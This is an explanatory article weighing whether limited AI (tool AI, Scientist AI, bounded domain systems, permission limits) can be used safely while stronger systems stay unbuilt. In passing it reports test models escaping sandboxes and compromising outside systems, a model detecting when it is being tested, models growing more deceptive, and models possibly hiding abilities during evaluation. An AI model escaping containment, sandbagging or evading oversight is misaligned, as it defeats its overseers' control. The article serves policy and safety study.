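# Can limited AI be deployed safely while more capable systems stay unbuilt?

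## What limited AI is and what the proposal claims

Limited AI is an AI system that its developer keeps below some level of ability, breadth or independence so that it cannot cause a catastrophe. Many people who fear the most advanced AI propose using such systems and leaving more capable ones unbuilt. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now. She thinks today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy.

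The proposal depends on two claims. The safety claim is that people can use limited AI without unacceptable harm. The restraint claim is that developers will leave systems above the limit unbuilt. Tests and incident records bear mainly on the safety claim, while laws, profits and the conduct of rival companies bear mainly on the restraint claim.

### Models, agents and open weights

A model, the core of a modern AI system, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output. The longest and most expensive stage is pretraining, which gives a language model its basic abilities, according to UA.News in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Because a model's abilities come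 from training and engineers don't specify them directly, developers learn much of what a model can do only once it exists. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions of its own, such as running code or using websites. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act on other systems. The same model can often serve as a chat assistant or an agent, depending on the software around it. A limit on independence may therefore leave the model unchanged and restrict only what people connect it to.

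Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define an aligned system, roughly, as one that acts as its users or designers intend. Such a system could do great damage but does not. Limiting a system provides safety differently, by leaving it unable to do such damage, whatever goals it or its user has.

Most companies keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers use them through a website or a paid connection. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, change and run. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. They also warn that users can remove the safeguards of open models fairly easily, and that once weights are published, their spread can't be reversed.

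### Building, internal use and release

Discussions of "deploying" AI often don't distinguish between building a system, using it internally and releasing it. A developer builds a system by training the model. Internal use means that the developer's staff or automated processes use the model for tasks such as writing code or checking other models. Release means giving outsiders access, either through a service that the developer can later withdraw or through a permanent download.

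A company can slow training, internal deployment and release separately, as Anthropic did in 2026. Reuters, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and recently paused the general release of new ones. It also adopted a 14-day wait before any new advanced model may help build its successors. Only the pretraining delay kept a more capable model from existing during that time.

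The distinction matters because a model can cause harm before it is released. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models being tested had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got from external test environments into the real systems of three organizations. Rodriguez adds that hackers can steal a model as soon as it exists, and that a capable enough model might try to escape.

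Using AI internally also helps companies build more capable systems. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says that its agents now do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers work. The fear is that this will end in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Advocates of limited AI need a claim about restraint in building, not just in release, so a company that withholds a strong model from the public but has it design the next one does not support their case.

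### How the two claims combine

Either claim can hold without the other, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Developers leave stronger systems unbuilt | Someone builds stronger systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited AI is safe to use** | The proposal works: society gets the benefits of limited AI and avoids the dangers above the limit | Limited AI does no unacceptable harm, but the danger arrives from systems above the limit |
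| **Limited AI is not safe to use** | The worst systems stay unbuilt, but permitted ones cause unacceptable harm until someone lowers the limit or adds safeguards | Harm comes from permitted systems and from stronger ones |

A good safety record for chat assistants therefore has no bearing on the restraint claim. A treaty that every developer obeyed would not make the permitted systems harmless, either. Bengio and colleagues report that existing models already surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of ability relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the models' safeguards. Scoring well on a benchmark is well short of producing a weapon, but these findings show that the safety claim needs its own argument even for systems already on the market.

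Lowering the limit makes the safety claim easier to defend. But it also makes it harder to defend the claim that more capable systems will stay unbuilt, because a lower limit forbids more systems that would be useful and profitable, which gives developers more reason to break it.

### The safety range and the capability frontier

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a simple model of what any such limit has to achieve. He places AI systems on a single scale of power, which covers both what a system can do and what its operators allow it to do. An actor's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range is the span of power within which it can build and deploy systems safely. If *F* stands for the frontier and *R* for the top of the safety range, the actor is safe only while

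*F* ≤ *R*.

The scale includes permissions, so an actor can raise *F* without training anything, for example by giving an old model access to the internet and a bank account.

Carlsmith names three factors that keep *F* below *R*. Safety progress, such as better control over a model's goals or tighter limits on its surroundings, raises *R*. Capability restraint, the ability to slow, stop or steer the development of more capable AI, holds *F* back. Risk evaluation, which Carlsmith describes in *AI for AI safety* as the ability to track and forecast the level of risk, is indispensable because *R* can't be observed directly. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that removes the danger (safety progress), a weak flashlight that helps them see it (risk evaluation), and the option of standing still (capability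 restraint). The limited AI proposal relies mainly on capability restraint, but it also needs risk evaluation, since somebody must judge whether the stopping point is safe.

When there are many developers, the condition has to hold for each of them separately, since one developer's caution does not make the others cautious. *F* and *R* also differ between developers, so a model that one company can handle safely may lie outside a careless competitor's range.

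Carlsmith acknowledges that his model leaves out the many dimensions of ability and the degrees of safety, and that it treats building and deploying as one act. The last simplification matters most for limited AI, because a company might be able to train and study a model safely on a sealed computer but have no safe way to release it. The safety range for building can therefore extend to more capable models than the range for release.

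### A fixed ceiling or a moving one

"Limited" is a relative term, and proposals define it against different things. Some set a fixed ceiling. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and explicitly exempted systems already on the market (*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, 2023). The campaign group PauseAI also set its ceiling at GPT-4 in an earlier version of its FAQ, but the current version calls for a ban on "more powerful general AI systems" without naming a model.

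With that change of wording, anyone who claims that existing systems are safe has far more to defend now than in 2023. At that time, "keep what exists and build nothing stronger" meant keeping GPT-4. By late 2026 it covered OpenAI's Astra, a model so good at hacking that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. Rodriguez reports that Astra could detect around half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not say whether it was safe.

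A different proposal would permit any system at least *L* months behind the frontier. The permitted level at time *t* is then *F*(*t* − *L*). If the frontier leaves the safety range in month *T*, and the range does not grow, permitted systems leave it in month *T* + *L*, so the rule only provides a delay of *L* months. If *L* were the 3 to 12 months by which open-weight models trail the frontier, the delay would be short, though valuable if researchers used it to study the newer system and raise *R*. This proposal is compatible with the safety claim but gives up the restraint claim, because it depends on someone continuing to build the newest model.

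Other proposals fall between these and would raise the ceiling once some condition is met. PauseAI would lift its ban once people know how to build provably safe AI and have it under democratic control. The effect of such a proposal depends on how strict the condition is and who decides whether developers have met it.

### From tool AI to a ban on superintelligence

The modern debate goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In it he criticized the institute, a small research group that wanted to design a safe superhuman agent, and suggested building a tool instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. He said that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best serve some aim, given the available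 data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the result to a person, who decides what to do. He thought that even a very intelligent system would be "far more safe" in tool mode. Yudkowsky (2012) disputed this in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*.

Some people had already told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of other teams. He replied that the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, but he did not work out what those measures would be.

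He would limit an AI's independence but let its ability grow. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) took a related approach, describing general intelligence as a broad collection of AI services rather than the single mind with goals that earlier writers had pictured. The 2023 letter shifted the emphasis to how capable AI systems are. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute issued a statement demanding that nobody develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Wikipedia's *Superintelligence ban* lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories.

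The idea reached the US Congress in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass but noted that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Its sponsors define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). The bill would delay, but not ban, a wide range of systems that are more capable than today's models but don't meet that definition.

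Few supporters want AI to stay at its present level permanently. The Future of Life Institute, in *Our Position on AI*, backs a pause on frontier experiments and a moratorium on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued for a ban in a 2025 book, write in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* (If Anyone Builds It) that such a regime should not last forever.

Opponents reject the proposal for different reasons. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In calling it infeasible, he rejects the restraint claim. He would consider it undesirable even if everyone could be made to stop,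 because he expects great benefits from stronger AI and believes that developers can build it safely. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, but he wants them to rise over time, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Others hold that their country should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, trace the view to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else, that national security therefore depends on who builds it first, and that rivals are already racing or soon will. They add that alignment researchers may need more capable models, to study and to use as assistants. If so, a halt that keeps *F* fixed would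 also slow the work that raises *R*.

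## Choosing a limit that leaves the system useful

A ban on all AI would satisfy the safety claim, but almost nobody would accept it. Anyone who adopts the proposal therefore has to find a limit that removes the danger and keeps as much of the useful work as possible. This is difficult because the abilities that make a system useful often also make it dangerous.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

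In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes between an AI system's autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, considers systems with a high degree of all three the most dangerous. He argues that this combination makes people as effective as they are, and that an AI with it could replace them wholesale and escape their control.

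A system without autonomy has to wait for a person to act on its answers. One without generality can't deal with obstacles outside its field, such as people who want to switch it off. One without much intelligence may try to get around its operators but will usually fail. Aguirre's examples show how much useful AI lacks at least one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but narrow. A modest personal assistant can be autonomous and general but weak, and a question-answering "oracle" can be general and highly intelligent but passive. He thinks systems with two of the properties will take major effort to manage.

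Aguirre's argument works better for loss of control than for misuse. A passive system that knows as much about viruses as a leading virologist has little autonomy, but a terrorist can act on the information it provides. Aguirre allows for this in a footnote, where he suggests stricter rules for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive.

The three properties also tend to rise together. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one usually increases the others, and that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A simple calculation shows one reason. Suppose a task takes *n* steps and the system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. Aguirre notes that at 97 percent accuracy per step, a 20-step task succeeds only about half the time. Solving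 for *n*, the longest task that the system completes half the time has

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

steps, which is about 23 at 97 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. Real steps are not independent, and systems can notice and repair their own mistakes, so the numbers are only illustrative. But they show how a developer who only wants more accurate answers also ends up with a system that can work alone for much longer.

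### Limiting autonomy

Karnofsky's tool AI leaves every action to a person, so its errors do damage only if somebody acts on them. Such a system could still diagnose a patient, design a bridge or find the weak point in a contract. It would be slower than a system that acts on its own, because a person has to read each answer and act on it.

Aguirre uses "tool AI" more broadly, for any AI that people can reliably control. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he allows a tool some autonomy if its developer can guarantee limits on what it does. The guarantee must include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Two people can therefore both support "tool AI" but disagree about whether it includes agents.

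*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system without autonomy, called Scientist AI. Developers train today's models partly to imitate people and partly to earn rewards, and Bengio and colleagues argue that both methods can teach a system to deceive people or protect itself. They would instead train Scientist AI to explain what it observes. Its world model generates theories that could account for the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer.

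Even a system that only makes predictions can change the world. If a trusted forecaster predicts that a candidate will lose an election, her supporters may stay at home and make the prediction come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask Scientist AI about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They would also fix the training objective independently of the system's effects, so that the system can't improve its score by changing events. The objective has a single best solution, and they expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it and so make it safer. In experiments they cite, by contrast, current systems became more prone to deception when developers trained them with more computing power.

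Scientists could use the system to form hypotheses and plan experiments. Bengio and colleagues also want it to help researchers build superintelligence more safely, so they do not intend it as a permanent ceiling. A third use is as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent takes an action *a*, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and permit the action only if

P(harm | *a*, context) < *τ*,

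where *τ* is the level of risk that people are willing to tolerate. This use brings agents back, and the protection is only as good as the probability estimates. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it provides no measurement of how useful a Scientist AI would be compared with an ordinary model.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky questioned whether people could judge a plan just because a machine had displayed it. A driver can check a route from Google Maps because few of its consequences matter. A plan for curing a disease or reforming an economy has far more that matter, so the system has to select which ones to show. Selecting well requires knowledge of what people care about, and giving a machine that knowledge was the problem Karnofsky had hoped to avoid.

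The writer Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents would beat tools in the market because a tool has to wait for a person at every step. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, since they can choose which experiments to run, which data to learn from and how to use their computing time.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, sums up the objections to tool AI as three problems. People who control a system have strong incentives to break a tools-only rule, because agents are more useful. Those who keep to the letter of the rule can still exploit its vague wording. And a sufficiently intelligent tool may try to become more like an agent, since agency helps with almost any goal.

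Events since then support the prediction about incentives. Early chat assistants were close to Karnofsky's tool, but Aguirre thinks this was mostly because they weren't competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions. As they improved, AI companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". OpenAI launched Operator, which uses websites on a customer's behalf, and Deep Research, which searches the internet in many steps and writes a report. In early 2026 an open-source agent, OpenClaw, became very popular. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan credited coding agents with making language models so influential in his audience's work in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*

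Deep Research also shows the problem with vague wording. The customer asks a question and gets an answer, as with a tool, but the system chooses which searches to run and which pages to open, as an agent does. A ban on "agents" would leave companies and regulators arguing about whether it covered such products. A rule about permissions would be easier to apply. It could set limits on how many steps a system may take before a person looks at its work, and on what it may change, buy or send.

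There is less evidence that AI tools turn themselves into agents. The models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were already working as agents. In the commercial products, companies turned models into agents by giving them new tools and training them to use those tools.

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor share Yudkowsky's doubt about human review, though they disagree with him on most other points. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they consider a rule that a person must approve every action an AI takes. They expect that in most cases the reviewer would approve actions without really checking them, or the product would lose to a less safe competitor. A limit on autonomy therefore has to bind competitors too, and reviewers need enough time and knowledge to reject an action when they should.

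### Limiting generality

A narrow system can do harm only within its field. A chess program may find moves that no grandmaster would foresee, but, as Aguirre points out, it will only play chess. Narrow systems already recognize speech, generate images and make scientific predictions, often better than people do. They can't take on tasks their developers didn't plan for or draw connections to other fields.

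Drexler tries to recover that breadth by combining many systems. In his Comprehensive AI Services model, each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or checking a design. An engineering project might use one service to propose designs, another to test them, and others to criticize the results, while people choose among the options.

Drexler would let a service have broad knowledge but limit its task and the information and resources that pass into and out of it. A translation service works better if it knows a lot about the world, and he considers translation safe even at a superhuman level. Allowing broad knowledge makes his approach easier to combine with language models, which learn from enormous collections of text. It also makes the limit easier to remove, because such a model may be able to do very different work if somebody changes its instructions.

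The services model doesn't limit how capable AI as a whole can become. It includes superintelligent services and services that develop new ones, so AI research would speed up and, in Carlsmith's terms, the frontier *F* would keep rising. Drexler acknowledges that such services could help people build dangerous general agents and empower bad actors. He also calls for more research on how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent. Anyone using his design for limited AI would have to leave out, or at least tightly restrict, the services that make AI more capable.

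Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents would have no compelling advantage over a good set of services. Companies have since put most of their money into a few general models. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the appeal of generality as a ladder, where each step up reduces the effort programmers need to get a computer to do something new. With a language model, building a translation program is almost trivial. A developer who splits the work among separate services gives up some of this reduction in effort. Aguirre, who also favors modular systems, concedes that they might take more engineering, but he expects a cap on computing power to make them the more practical choice.

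### Limiting intelligence

A developer can also keep a system general, and even let it act, but hold its skill below its supervisors'. The supervisors can then follow what it does, notice when it goes wrong and stop it before it outwits them. Aguirre compares the general-purpose systems of early 2025 to a smart but limited temporary worker. Such systems can summarize documents, draft letters, answer customers and write simple programs, which is all many people want from a chatbot.

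Weaker models already exist and are cheaper to run, so developers could adopt this limit without inventing anything. They would give up the hardest scientific and technical work, where even a small improvement in skill can be worth a lot. If society values AI mainly for new medicines and materials, it loses more from this limit than from a limit on autonomy, which still lets people get advice from a highly capable system.

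Training alone does not determine how intelligent a system is in use. Aguirre notes that some abilities improve when a model uses more computation on an answer, for example by generating several solutions and checking each one. He estimates that o3, an OpenAI model announced in late 2024, used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose puzzles might take a competent person 10 to 100 seconds. By his figures, an ordinary language model producing text at human speed for 100 seconds would use at most about 10¹⁸ operations, so o3 used at least a thousand times as many. People can also connect a released model to better tools. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole system, with all the computation and software its users can give it.

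### Worked example: a drug-search assistant

A developer can combine the three limits and fit them to a particular job. Mateusz calls the result Bounded AI. Such a system may have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints that prevent serious damage there. To judge a design, he asks how large its effects could become and how easily people could interrupt them, inside and outside the domain. He wants the tightest bounds outside the domain, where operators have the least control. The less certain operators are about a system's abilities, the more confident they need to be that they can stop it.

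One of his examples is an assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them in the laboratory.

| Part of the design | Drug-search assistant |
|---|---|
| Domain | Medical and biochemical research: searching the literature and the internet, setting up computer searches for drug candidates, designing and running tests |
| Required abilities | Understanding the relevant papers; browsing and using research tools; turning findings into a chemical search; designing tests and correcting faults while they run |
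| Forbidden abilities | A good understanding of human psychology and social dynamics, which would help it persuade people; computer engineering that would let it copy itself or escape |
| Possible harm | A reaction that damages equipment; a drug that turns out to have disastrous effects |
| Safety measures | An independent check of every experiment before it starts; a preference for drugs similar to those already tested; tests on simulated organs; full animal and human trials |

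Suppose a team wants a treatment for a lung disease. The assistant reads what others have tried and decides which kinds of molecule to search and where to begin. When the search produces a candidate, the assistant designs an experiment. A person, or an automated checker that does not use AI, must approve the experiment as safe before the assistant runs it in laboratory glassware or on organoids, small pieces of lab-grown tissue that imitate an organ. People organize trials only after promising results, and in those trials they also look for effects that appear late or in unusual patients.

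This assistant is an agent, since it runs experiments and corrects faults as they occur. Mateusz makes that acceptable by keeping its work inside one field and requiring a check before each physical step. The preference for familiar drugs reduces the risk of searching too hard for a high score. Such a search can find a molecule that scores well for the wrong reason, and the less a molecule resembles anything people have tested, the less they know about what it will do. The preference also makes the assistant less likely to find a completely new kind of drug.

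Developers would have more trouble with the forbidden abilities. The assistant has to read scientific English and use the internet, and the models that do this best have learned from huge amounts of human writing, which also teaches them a lot about people. Mateusz suggests leaving politics and society out of the training data for drug research, but nobody can be sure that a model trained this way would understand papers and websites as well as competing models. Similarly, an assistant that operates research software needs some skill with computers, and its developer would have to show that it has too little skill to escape.

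The design addresses only accidental harms. But a system that is good at finding molecules with a chosen effect on the body might also help somebody find a poison, and forbidding the two abilities would not prevent that. Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage, and gives medical research as an example. A fuller design would also control who may use the assistant and what effects they may search for.

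He excludes domains where the possible damage is large and people understand the field too poorly to tell whether their bounds are tight enough. His example is automating AI safety research, although he thinks Bounded AI could take over parts of it that people can reliably check.

### Whether a useful system is already too general

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any system can be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to change the world's situation. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they discuss an idea they heard years ago from senior figures in AI, which was that a very persuasive system would convince politicians everywhere to ban dangerous AI. The system would only talk, so it would need no robots or laboratory.

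They reply that talking is not a narrow task. A world leader who knew the system's reputation would be on guard, so the system would have to predict how people might react to many different statements and find the few that led to the intended result. They argue that an AI that can do this can probably think any thought a person can, and could use the same skills against its operators. Hoping it would only persuade politicians, they say, is like training an AI to drive red cars and relying on it being unable to drive blue ones.

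Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that only writes mathematical proofs, which a simple program then checks. People would hardly need to read its output, so it would have little chance to manipulate them. But they have not heard a convincing example of a theorem that would stop another developer from building a dangerous AI. "I am safe to use" is not a mathematical statement, and anyone who could turn it into one would already know enough to design a safe AI without the proof. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse supporters of such plans of imagining a tightly restricted system when discussing safety and an almost unlimited one when discussing benefits.

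Mateusz takes the opposite view, which he calls the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" conjecture. It treats each ability as a separate dimension, so that a list of scores *c* = (*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₖ) describes a system. Let *B*(*c*) be the benefit that the system can deliver and *D*(*c*) the damage it can do. If *b* is the benefit people want and *d* the level of damage they can't accept, the Goldilocks zone contains every system with

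*B*(*c*) ≥ *b* and *D*(*c*) < *d*.

He conjectures that systems in this zone can safely deliver the key benefits of superintelligence. They would be very strong in some abilities and weak in others. Whether any system falls in the zone depends heavily on *b*. Yudkowsky and Soares set *b* at preventing everyone else from building superintelligence, and they have found nothing that qualifies.

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, is a good example for a more modest *b*. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which biologists often need when they study a disease or look for a drug. It is very good at this one task and cannot pursue plans of its own. Mateusz thinks that it could remove important bottlenecks in biology and that it will not cause an existential catastrophe by itself. AlphaFold shows that the zone contains at least one system for that kind of benefit, but it does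 not read papers or run a laboratory, so we can't infer from it whether the drug-search assistant would also fall inside the zone.

His evidence from language models is weaker. He points out that in early 2025 OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play perfect tic-tac-toe. Such gaps suggested that a model can have one ability without another, though he says it isn't clear how long the gaps will last. Nobody chose these weaknesses, and the next round of training may remove them. A developer who wants to depend on a weakness has to know how to create and maintain it.

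The dispute is clearer if we separate using limited AI to produce ordinary goods, such as medicines, software and teaching, from using it to stop others from building stronger AI. To produce ordinary goods, a system has to be better at a task than the alternatives, and AlphaFold is a strong example. To stop others, it has to overcome intelligent people who may be determined to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much more convincing for this second use, because a system that could defeat any rival developer could probably defeat its own operators too.

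Advocates of limited AI can rely on laws and treaties, rather than on the limited AI itself, to stop people from building more capable systems. The permitted systems then only need to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a worldwide regime that allowed only proof-writing AI could perhaps work, but they add that the protection would come from the regime rather than the AI.

Limited AI might still help indirectly. Mateusz hopes that a profitable and safe alternative would weaken the idea that companies have to race to AGI. A reader of his post replied that convincing the leading companies would not be enough, because many others will soon be able to build dangerous systems and one of them will do so. Aguirre wants governments to use AI tools to prove that an off switch works and to rewrite insecure software in a verified form. These uses would help countries that had already decided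 to stop but would not force the others to join them.

Yudkowsky and Soares have one argument that also applies to ordinary goods. Computers overtook people at chess in the 1990s, but this had little effect on the economy. ChatGPT made people expect a big economic change, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this was because it was general and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was not. If they are right, limiting generality would sacrifice much of what people want from AI, even if a few narrow systems turned out to be as valuable as AlphaFold.

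Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little. There are already plenty of nuclear physicists and medical researchers, so developers could give them better tools without trying to build artificial researchers. He admits that some cures would come later and calls this a real loss. He accepts it because people can still enjoy a benefit that arrives late but may never recover from a catastrophe. That is a good reason for society as a whole to wait, but patients who die before a cure arrives will never benefit from it.

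### Limiting power instead of ability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They would let them grow and restrict what systems can do with them. People worry that greater capability will give AI systems more power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that this power will then lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor want to break the link between capability and power.

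Many methods for limiting AI systems come from older branches of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system receives only the access it needs for its task. The drug-search assistant, for example, would be able to control the equipment for an approved experiment but not order chemicals or send email. A circuit breaker stops the system automatically when some measurement passes a safety threshold, and a fail-safe puts it into a harmless state when it malfunctions. Designers can also make its actions reversible, and monitors can call in a person when something unusual happens.

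They argue that such controls can work because AI will not be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters a great deal to their case because people set the permissions and respond to the alarms, so an AI that could talk them into almost anything could undo many of the controls.

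They also expect companies to want good controls, since unreliable AI makes costly errors. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. They think regulators can deal with the remaining pressure to cut corners, as they did in aviation and food production. They leave out military AI, although a government might accept serious risks there to get ahead.

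Their approach can keep *F* low on Carlsmith's scale while models improve, because the scale counts permissions as well as ability. The approach does not support the restraint claim, because they see no need to leave stronger systems unbuilt. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

This approach may fail if a system is capable enough to change its own permissions. Mateusz notes that controls added after training work only if the model is too weak in some respects to get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI limited its models' power by testing them in an isolated environment, but they broke out because they were good at hacking. Tight permissions may be enough for a system that is poor at hacking and manipulation. As it improves at either, its operators need stronger controls or a limit on the ability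 itself.

### How much value existing systems still hold

If people have used only a small part of what existing AI can do for them, they would give up less by stopping here than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not want AI to stop, cite a study that offers some evidence on this. It found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of these users used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours and raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

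Dividing the second range by the first gives a gain of about 25 percent for each hour in which people used AI. If they had used the same systems for 20 percent of their working time, with the same benefit per hour, productivity would have risen by about 5 percent. This estimate is probably too high, since people tend to start with the tasks where AI helps most. The study also describes systems from 2024. Both the technology and its use have changed a great deal since then, so we can't use the figures to estimate how much value remains in the systems of late 2026.

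Narayanan made a more recent version of the argument in his July 2026 keynote. He described four stages: models gain new abilities, companies turn them into products, early users try those products, and organizations change the way they work. He said the last stage takes decades and had not really started even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. He compared it with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. They took about 40 years to learn to reorganize the whole building around the assembly line.

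A more capable model would not necessarily shorten this process. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic made to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant someone already suspected the disease. The hospitals needed better testing and a better choice of data, which developers can provide without building a more powerful AI.

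Use may also have been low because the systems were not yet good enough. In that case, stronger models would add value that reorganization could not get from the old ones. Mateusz mentions that AI may learn to fit itself into a company's existing systems with little human help, which would remove much of the delay. Narayanan also makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, which he says could make AI's future impact very different from its past impact.

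The evidence on adoption is mainly about the benefit to society. A company deciding whether to build a stronger model compares its own expected profit with its rivals', and it can gain customers by being slightly ahead even if those customers have hardly begun to use the AI they already have.

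## Showing that a system is below the limit

After people have chosen a limit, someone has to show that a particular system is below it. Aircraft engineers start from a specification and can check each part against it, but Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI developers have no full specification. Further training can also change what a finished model does, and a company that rents a model may not learn that the supplier has changed it.

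Engineers in several industries use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The case for limited AI relies on the first argument, inability, while Narayanan and Kapoor's restricted permissions rely on the second, control. An inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction, whereas a control argument fails as soon as somebody steals the weights and runs the model without the controls.

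### The inability argument step by step

First, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) lists the ways the model or its users could cause an unacceptable outcome. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, a terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions for a biological weapon. In another, a model earns money and copies itself across the internet until it has gathered substantial resources.

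Trying these strategies out would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are harmless but require some of the same abilities. For the terrorist's chatbot, the proxy might be answering more than half of a set of questions about weapons development correctly. For the self-copying model, it might be opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. These tasks are informative mainly when the model fails, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a weapon presumably can't guide anyone through building it. If the model passes, it may still be harmless, but its developer has one less reason to think so and needs a harder proxy.

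Testers also need to elicit the model's full ability, because a low score may only mean that they wrote a poor prompt. Clymer and colleagues want testers to perform the proxy tasks themselves and fine-tune the model on the recordings. If the model still fails, the evidence for inability is much stronger. It isn't conclusive, because the model might succeed by a method the recordings don't contain, the testers might have too few recordings, or the fine-tuning might go wrong. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training to hide what it can do. Clymer and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand well when this kind of elicitation is reliable.

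The team then argues from failure on the tasks to safety in use. If *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ are the strategies on its list and *T*ᵢ is the proxy task for *S*ᵢ, the argument runs:

- A catastrophe happens only if someone carries out at least one of *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ.
- Carrying out *S*ᵢ requires a model that can do *T*ᵢ.
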